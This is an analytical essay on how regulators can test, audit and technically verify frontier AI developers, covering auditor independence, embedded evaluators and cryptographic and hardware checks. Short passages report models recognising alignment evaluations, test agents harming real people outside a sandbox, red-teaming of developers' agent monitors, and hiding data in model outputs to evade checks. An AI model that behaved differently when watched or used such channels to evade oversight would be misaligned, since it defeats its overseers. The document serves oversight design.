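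A purchased account can't replace official access, because evaluators need the version without guardrails, which customers usually can't buy. Some tests are also too dangerous to run through an ordinary account. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people outside the test, and it paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design before resuming most of its work about two months later. A regulator that wants to test without warning will need precautions like these in place permanently, because it won't have time to set them up for each test.

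Retests should follow every important update and every serious incident. The rule has to define what counts as important, or developers will decide for themselves. It could list new weights, weaker filters on dangerous subjects, and new tools that let a model act outside the conversation. Random tests can cover smaller changes.

Random tests are also the only ones a developer can't schedule around. Suppose the regulator has a 1/4 chance of retesting a model each month, using five new tests that together detect a violation with probability 0.83. It then has about a 75% chance of catching a violation that lasts six months. If 40% of evaders can beat every test, as in the earlier example, that chance drops to about 49%. A regulator that tests only before release can't catch a violation that begins with a later update.

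### What a clean record leaves open

Models increasingly notice when they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A good result in such a test shows how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. It may behave the same way in ordinary use, but the test can't establish that.

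Testing is also weak evidence about rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts find no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of about 3/n. So 300 attempts without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, evaluators would need about three million attempts without a failure. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what users ask, which evaluators can't guarantee for uses nobody has thought of yet.

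A more basic problem is that evaluators don't know how to test for some of the things regulators care about. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that evaluators may remain unable to test for many important properties, even if they can be sure they have the right model and the process is secure. In a March 2026 *Summary* of that work, their institute, MIRI, said that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Better scheduling won't fix this. Tests also can't reveal why a developer's model behaves differently in public, or cover a model that the developer never declared.

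### Secret tests and the right to object

A developer whose release a regulator has blocked will want to see the questions its model failed, and it has a good case, because test-makers make mistakes. After removing questions that people found too hard, Kelly and colleagues checked the remaining 251 groups of questions for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar faults, and threw out 115 (46%). Even after that, a second check found that about 3% of the answers marked wrong were possibly correct. Safety questions often need more judgement than simple counting does, so their error rate could easily be higher. If only the regulator may see the questions, mistakes like these could block a release and nobody outside the regulator could challenge them.

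But the regulator can't safely reuse any question that a developer has seen. A developer could object to each unfavourable result and gradually learn what is in the pool. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous to disclose, even to the developer's lawyers.

The regulator can partly resolve this conflict by publishing a representative sample of its questions. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions, and these alone ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full set, with a correlation of 0.97. A developer can use such a sample to see what kind of test it faces and object to the method in advance, but not to check whether the regulator correctly marked an answer to a particular secret question.

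Before a penalty becomes final, the developer should be able to see the questions that counted against it, the model's answers, and the reasons for the marks, so that it can object. The regulator would then retire those questions and pay for new ones. If a question is too dangerous to hand over, an independent expert with the necessary clearance could review it for the developer. The regulator should still be able to delay a release while an objection is pending, because otherwise a developer could object simply to get its model onto the market, but it should have to decide by a deadline.

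## Choosing outside auditors and giving them access

A test can show how a model behaves, but not whether managers overruled the safety team or how many of the developer's internal AI agents run unmonitored. Finding that out is an auditor's job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

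Even a little outside scrutiny can help. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, two people did the same at OpenAI in three weeks. Both companies presumably already had good engineers working on these systems.

An auditor can also reject a developer's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating AI research, and didn't think that part adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

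An audit's value depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see, how much the audit covers, who reads the findings, and what happens when the developer disputes them.

### Who selects and who pays

A developer that selects its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose its safety practices are mediocre, and each of three auditors has an even chance of approving them. If it hires all three privately and publishes only the best report, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one approval. A regulator can prevent this by making developers register every audit before it starts, so that readers know about any that developers didn't publish.

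An auditor that depends on a developer's money has a reason to please that developer. Brundage and colleagues want to ban payment that depends on the audit's result, but they point out that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that works only for frontier developers, and earns the same from each, would need at least ten of them to stay within the 10% limit, and there may not be that many.

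METR avoids the problem by relying on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. This has worked well for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but donors may not want to pay for routine audits of a whole industry. METR also uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses, which they could withdraw along with its access.

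### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to select and pay auditors comes from factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The state required many polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative.

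About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat about a fifth of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Repeat measurements put the real figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that some were invented. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, apparently because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

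The experiment combined random assignment, central payment and re-checks, so it can't show how much each contributed. The deterrence condition suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a lot. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and will keep the contract for five more years only if it overlooks a violation. If a regulator re-checks one audit in five and half of those re-checks expose the omission, the chance of exposure is 10%. If the auditor also loses the contract when exposed, the additional penalty must be at least $45 million to remove the financial incentive to overlook the violation, and a penalty that large would bankrupt many evaluators. If the regulator assigns auditors and pays them a fixed fee, the developer has no contract to offer, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

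Central payment of auditors should carry over to frontier AI fairly well, since a levy on developers could fund it. Random assignment is harder because only a handful of organisations can do this work. After excluding those with a conflict of interest or without the right expertise, a regulator might have only one left.

Only part of an AI audit can be re-checked the way a pollution audit can. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company's monitoring is adequate. A second team can still check facts, such as whether the transcripts exist and whether the test scores come out the same. Because the market is small, the regulator could afford to re-check the facts in every audit instead of a fifth of them.

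### What the auditor can see

Auditors rarely have time to read everything, so it matters who chooses what they read. Suppose a developer made 200 safety decisions in a year and broke its own rules in five of them. An auditor who examines 20 at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five, and one who examines 60 has an 84% chance. If the developer chooses the files, the chance may be close to zero even if it hands over many.

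Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, but other industries manage similar risks. Brundage and colleagues mention the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members may read a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. The testing environment should protect the auditor's tests as well as the developer's secrets, because a developer that can watch the tests can learn to pass them.

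If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its books. They also want independent mediators to settle disputes over access quickly. Otherwise, a developer could argue about a request until the audit ended.

The audit should cover the whole organisation. An auditor who examines only the model on sale may correctly approve it while the developer's staff use a stronger version without filters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI systems for deception and is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if people accept this argument, but the argument seems right. The auditor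 should also be able to widen the scope during the audit, since many problems come to light only after someone starts looking.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits that find no serious problems can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Evidence the auditor needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
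|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of the model, with filters on and off; written statements by the company; a few interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
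| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; detailed accounts of computing use; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips; several independent teams; surprise inspections; rewards for informants | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

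The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. But auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and such deception is much of the problem when enforcing a standard against a developer that may be evading it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with enough early investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Until then, regulators can use audits to catch carelessness and exaggeration, but they need other methods to find a secret training run.

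Cost is a weak reason to stop at the lower levels. A $5 million annual audit is cheap if a violation could be worth $500 million to the developer. The scarce resources are people and technology. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits, although the paper is unusually frank about what each level can't detect.

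An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to expire when any of those conditions changes.

### Who reads the findings, and what happens in a dispute

The developer's board and, in some cases, the regulator should get the full report, while the public gets a version without dangerous or commercially sensitive details. Because auditors make mistakes, the developer should see a draft first and be able to correct facts, but not negotiate the conclusions. For example, the developer could have ten working days to point out errors, and the report could then include any remaining objections next to the findings. A regulator can also require auditors to report urgent dangers to it immediately, even if the developer disputes the draft.

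*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the detailed terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects the company from rumors, but it also means Apollo may be unable to report a skipped test even when an engineer admits to skipping it.

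### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of its competitors (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators are supposed to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

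On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in those clients trusting AI.

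When Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, it also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team of six has company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic does, however, keep its right to redact.

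Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two have provisionally agreed on another test of its monitoring.
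- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is the fourth.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor what a particular study needs, whereas an employee can wander into a meeting and hear about something nobody had thought to study. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Apollo's pilot resembles AAL-2 on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, but only for a few specific claims, and it shows little about the rest of the company.

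Gyges (2026) is probably the harshest critic of Anthropic's arrangement with METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw.

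The objection about authority is the strongest. A bank can't remove its supervisor, who works for the government, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The objection about independence is weaker, because METR has published findings critical of Anthropic, including its October review of the company's risk report. As for staffing, METR's website lists about 25 technical employees, so having six people at Anthropic and doing two assessments at OpenAI must already stretch its capacity.

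A law could provide the missing authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators and auditing among five principles for legislation. Until such a law passes, a developer that fears what evaluators will find can decline to have any.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The signatories promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord gave no dates.

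The dates came in early December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

| By the end of | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Its own staff watching over the safety of its models; an outside auditor under contract; a public plan, with dates, for technical safeguards |
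| January 2027 | Minimum standards of its own for those safeguards; if possible, a meeting at which independent board members check compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor by New Year, provided it names the firm. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and each company only has to "aim" to hold a meeting, so it would be hard to fault for not holding one. The order is also odd, because auditors will start work up to a month before the companies have the minimum standards that the auditors are presumably meant to check.

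Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a larger gap in the accord, which doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safety controls and ask it to examine a narrow selection of them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

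Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the criticism is correct. Anthropic, which is buying audits rather than selling them, conceded much the same in its Accenture announcement. It said there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

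There is still a reasonable case for starting with voluntary audits. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step towards self-regulation in many ways, though it leaves questions unanswered. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, so the realistic alternative in 2026 may have been no federal audits at all.

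Another argument for waiting is that the science is unsettled. Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing is "putting the cart before the horse", because there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A legislature that acted now might lock in bad methods, as with California's law. Pilots like METR's and Apollo's are a cheap way to find out what works.

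This argument applies to methods much more than to independence. Accountants have long known why an auditor shouldn't own shares in its client, and the Gujarat case is an example of what can happen when the client picks and pays the auditor. Governments could impose independence rules now and leave the technical methods open. A voluntary scheme also works worst on the developers that most need auditing, since they can choose a friendly auditor, narrow the scope or refuse to take part. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

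### Government, licensed firms or an industry body

If audits become compulsory, a government can employ its own testers, license private firms, or leave the auditing to an industry-run body.

| | Government testers | Licensed private verifiers | Industry standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The government | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The body |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Usually the developer | Members |
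| Main strength | Legal powers and classified knowledge | Specialist staff and competing methods | Knows the technology and can change rules quickly |
| Main weakness | Few staff, and exposure to political pressure | Firms may compete by being lenient | Members write the rules that bind them |

Government testers are the natural choice for evaluating weapons and hacking capabilities, because the best tests may depend on secret intelligence. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. But the agreements are voluntary, and a government that buys a developer's models may not be their strictest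 tester.

Licensing would let a government set the goals while private firms work out how to check that developers meet them. Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would approve the verifiers, check their results and withdraw the licence of any that performed badly. In Congress, a June 2026 discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* included a subtitle on independent verification. Developers could all choose the most lenient verifier, as banks did when choosing who rated their mortgage securities before 2008. Licensing prevents this only if the government is willing to revoke licences.

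An industry body could start soonest, because it needs no new agency and its members already employ most of the experts. American stockbrokers have one, FINRA, which examines and fines them under a federal agency's supervision. Without similar supervision, AI companies could weaken the rules they are judged by whenever those rules became inconvenient, and the largest companies could write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

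After the fraud at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI that could discipline auditors and would need government approval for its standards. Evaluators have also begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on results.

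The best way to audit a developer that may cheat is probably to have private specialists do most of the auditing under a public body that licenses them, assigns them, pays them from a levy on developers and re-checks their work. CAISI or its foreign counterparts could handle the classified tests. An industry body could suggest methods but shouldn't choose the auditors.

### A checklist for reading an audit report

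A reader who can't see the evidence can still learn a lot from how the auditor got it. A report with one or two flaws in that process may still be useful for a narrow claim, but readers can't tell how narrow unless the auditor discloses what the developer withheld.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | A regulator, or a lottery among qualified firms | The developer, which may have tried others first |
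| What does the auditor gain from the developer? | A fixed fee from a common fund | A large share of its income, or consulting work |
| What exactly did it examine? | Named models and processes, with dates | "Safety practices" |
| Who picked the records? | The auditor, at random | The developer |
| What did the developer refuse to show? | A list, with the effect on each conclusion | No mention of refusals |
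| What did the auditor take on trust? | A list of the company's unverified statements | No distinction between what it checked and what it heard |
| What would have counted as failure? | Criteria fixed before the work began | Criteria chosen afterwards, or none |
| Who could change the text? | The developer could correct facts and protect secrets, and the auditor disclosed every cut | The developer could block publication |
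| Who answers for mistakes? | A named lead auditor with a licence to lose | Nobody |
| When does the conclusion expire? | On a stated date, or after listed changes | Never |

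## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Anyone who reads a developer's records can leak them. A company may accept that risk with an auditor it knows, but a government is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read the code and weights of its best model. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem for decades. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to show that they are real, but it won't let foreigners find out how they work.

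### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Earlier proposals put a computer between the detector and the inspector to process the secret measurement and display only a green or red light. But the host worries that the computer will leak the secret, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

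Suppose Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without revealing that number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a new large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If the two buckets in each of those pairs match, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts those too. If each bag held 40 marbles and each bucket in the tenth pair held 7,312, Bob finds 7,352 in both and can't tell how many came from the bags. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference between the bags, there was a 90% chance that Bob would count that pair before she added the bags.

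*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same researchers, applies the idea to warheads. The inspector needs a reference warhead that everyone accepts as genuine. Neutrons passing through it would leave an image on a bank of detectors, much as X-rays do, and that image is secret. So the host preloads the detectors with the image's negative. When neutrons pass through a genuine warhead, the image and the negative add up to a uniform grey, and the inspector learns only that the warhead matches the reference. If someone has removed plutonium, the grey is uneven.

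A host with a fake warhead could preload the detectors with a negative that suits the fake. To guard against this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test. Half the time, the doctored set ends up behind the genuine warhead and exposes the fraud. A cheating host has a 1/32 chance of escaping detection over five rounds, which Glaser (2015) rounds to 95% confidence for the inspector. In 2012 simulations, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Philippe and colleagues later used the method to compare physical objects, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

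In many of the methods for AI, the inspected party likewise fixes its evidence first, the inspector then makes a random choice, and only the result of a comparison is revealed. Some also share the protocol's main weakness, which is that a match means nothing if the reference is fake.

### Fixing the evidence in advance

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, or to reconstruct a model's weights from their hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of Model M's weights in March without handing over the weights. If an inspector gets to test the weights in June, computing the hash again will show whether they have changed.

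A training run produces thousands of files, but one hash can cover them all. The developer hashes every file, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. With 30,000 files, the developer can later reveal any one of them together with about 15 of the intermediate hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the file was in the original set without seeing the others.

A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the developer handed the hash over. A developer can hash a forged log as easily as a real one, so somebody still has to check that the training it describes took place.

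### Re-running random parts of a training run

An inspector could repeat the whole run, but this would cost about as much as the original and still wouldn't settle the matter. Two honest runs with different random starting weights end with different models. Short stretches are more predictable. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a check that uses this:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one, it saves the state of the model at the start, the data it used and the weights at the end.
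2. It hashes these records and hands over the hash.
3. A random draw, which nobody could have predicted, selects some of the segments.
4. The inspector re-runs those segments from their saved starting points and compares the results with the saved weights.

Suppose a run has 30,000 segments, the developer falsified 300 of them, and the inspector re-runs a random 1%. Each falsified segment has a 99% chance of escaping the draw, so the chance of catching at least one is

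1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The inspector reaches this 95% using roughly 1% of the run's compute, but the result depends heavily on how many segments the developer had to falsify.

| Falsified segments | Chance of catching at least one, re-running 1% | Re-running 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If the developer needs to falsify only ten segments, the inspector has to re-run about 26% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

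The calculation assumes that the developer committed to the log before the inspector drew segments to check. Otherwise the developer could wait to see which segments were drawn and do only those honestly. The developer also must not learn which segments were drawn until training ends. If it knows there will be 300 checks in total and sees the last one in October, it can falsify the log in November, just as it could after the last visit in a yearly quota.

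Another assumption is that an honest re-run closely reproduces the original. Chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the inspector has to allow some deviation. *OVIG* (2026) keeps the deviation small by fixing everything except the chip, including the order of the data and the random seeds. If the inspector allows so much deviation that half the falsified segments pass, the 95% chance of detecting falsification falls to 78%. If the limit is so tight that honest segments fail once in a thousand times, an inspector who re-runs 300 of them has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

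Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on three kinds of small neural network, using faked runs, mislabelled data and corrupted updates. It wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. They also tried to detect cheating from summary statistics alone, but this could not distinguish an honest developer from a forger who replayed statistics from a genuine run. Only re-running caught these forgeries. The largest network had about 500,000 parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), far fewer than a modern language model, so the trial supports the principle but not its use on a frontier run.

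Finally, the calculation assumes that a falsified segment fails when someone re-runs it. Baker and colleagues warn that it may not in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written for the research organisation RAND. A developer could join the records of two different runs, leaving a discrepancy in only one segment, which a 1% check would nearly always miss. It could also submit code that appears to train the model but actually copies in weights computed earlier. Inspectors can make such forgeries harder by requiring a random order for the training data, or by checking that each saved model retains traces of the data it was most recently trained on. But a random order doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning, so this defence is weakest for a kind of training developers increasingly rely on.

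### Signed reports from secure chips

A chip could instead prove what it ran. Some processors have an isolated area whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to read. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains how such a processor can do this. The processor computes a hash of the program, runs it, and uses a secret key to sign a report containing that hash and another covering the input and output. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the program's hash against that of the approved program. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the inspector should also supply a fresh number for the report to include, so that nobody can present an old report as new.

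If the approved program is a safety test, the report can show that the registered weights got a certain score while the weights stay encrypted. The inspector may also want to keep the test questions secret from the developer. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a prototype for two parties that distrust each other. The parties lock a list of what each will contribute, check that the machine is genuine and follows the list, and only then submit anything.

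These reports work better for a single test than for a whole training run. Today's secure AI chips are suited to limited checks on one chip at a time, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but frontier training uses thousands of chips together.

Security is the more serious problem. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false reports that look genuine. Baker and colleagues found that individual researchers with small budgets had repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. In 2024, people discovered 55 vulnerabilities in such features from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in a chip they have already sold, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

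### Devices outside the chip

Inspectors can avoid relying on the developer's chips by attaching their own devices. Surveys such as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concentrate on mathematical proofs, but a simple electrical sensor can also reveal a lot. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped one around the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitor learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating.

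The chip's operator tried five ways of hiding forbidden training, such as alternating it with permitted work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate with any confidence.

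The recording of permitted work serves the same purpose as the reference warhead. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all the hidden training in one test run and raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have thought it was working. The trial also didn't include an operator who studied the monitor and then adjusted the disguise, as a serious evader would.

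A sensor can't replace re-running either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter can't confirm that the declared computation took place. An operator could declare work it never did and spend the electricity on something else. Re-running can show whether the declared work is genuine, and the meter can then show whether that work accounts for all the power.

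*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The devices hash everything that enters or leaves, and the inspector receives only the hashes. To make sure that nothing else gets out, the operator can watch the inspector's cable through a passive optical splitter, which copies the light without altering the signal. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The inspector later asks for a random sample of the original records. If 0.1% of all the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

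This is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The most serious gap they identify is that an operator could hide data in the model's answers. A checker has to tolerate small deviations in the answers because of rounding, and those deviations could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. In the worst case, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the chips' output exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for this that apparently slows a large model very little.

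### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running a segment or testing a model requires the actual weights, data and code. The developer doesn't want to send them to the inspector, and the inspector doesn't want the test run on the developer's machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. The developer brings the records there. The centre's computers confirm that the records match the hashes the developer handed over earlier, run the checks, and output only the result.

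Baker and colleagues split control between the inspector and the developer. The inspector supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the answer. The developer controls the space around them, including every cable, radio signal and person leaving the building, so it can trust that nothing but the answer gets out.

The answers themselves can still leak secrets. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a dishonest inspector could disguise questions about the developer's methods as safety tests. Twenty such answers could be enough to identify a secret number from about a million possibilities. The developer will therefore want to read the test code first, but it could then train its model to pass the tests. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to show that a private test does what its owner claims, though they accept that these may never be perfect. Limiting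 the number of answers would also help, but it would make the inspection less thorough.

The chips in the building also pose a difficulty, because the inspector may need the same type the developer used to reproduce its results closely, and a state might have tampered with that chip's design. Baker and colleagues suggest also running converted code on chips from another supplier. Simulating the developer's chips in software would be safer, but one expert they interviewed estimated that it would cost around 10,000 times as much as using real ones.

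### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof could make the shared building unnecessary for some checks. The developer runs the model on its own computers and produces a mathematical proof that the registered weights gave the stated answer. The inspector can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

Roughly speaking, the developer turns the computation into equations between polynomials, such as x² + 3x + 1, and the inspector tests the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the inspector picks from 2^61 possible points, a false equation has less than one chance in 10^15 of passing. This is much more reliable than re-running a sample, because the test is almost certain to detect a single false step anywhere in the computation.

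Proving training with the same certainty takes too long to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The paper's own method proves the finished model's test score, which is easier. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what score the weights get. The developer can't train on the questions because it sees them only after committing to the weights.

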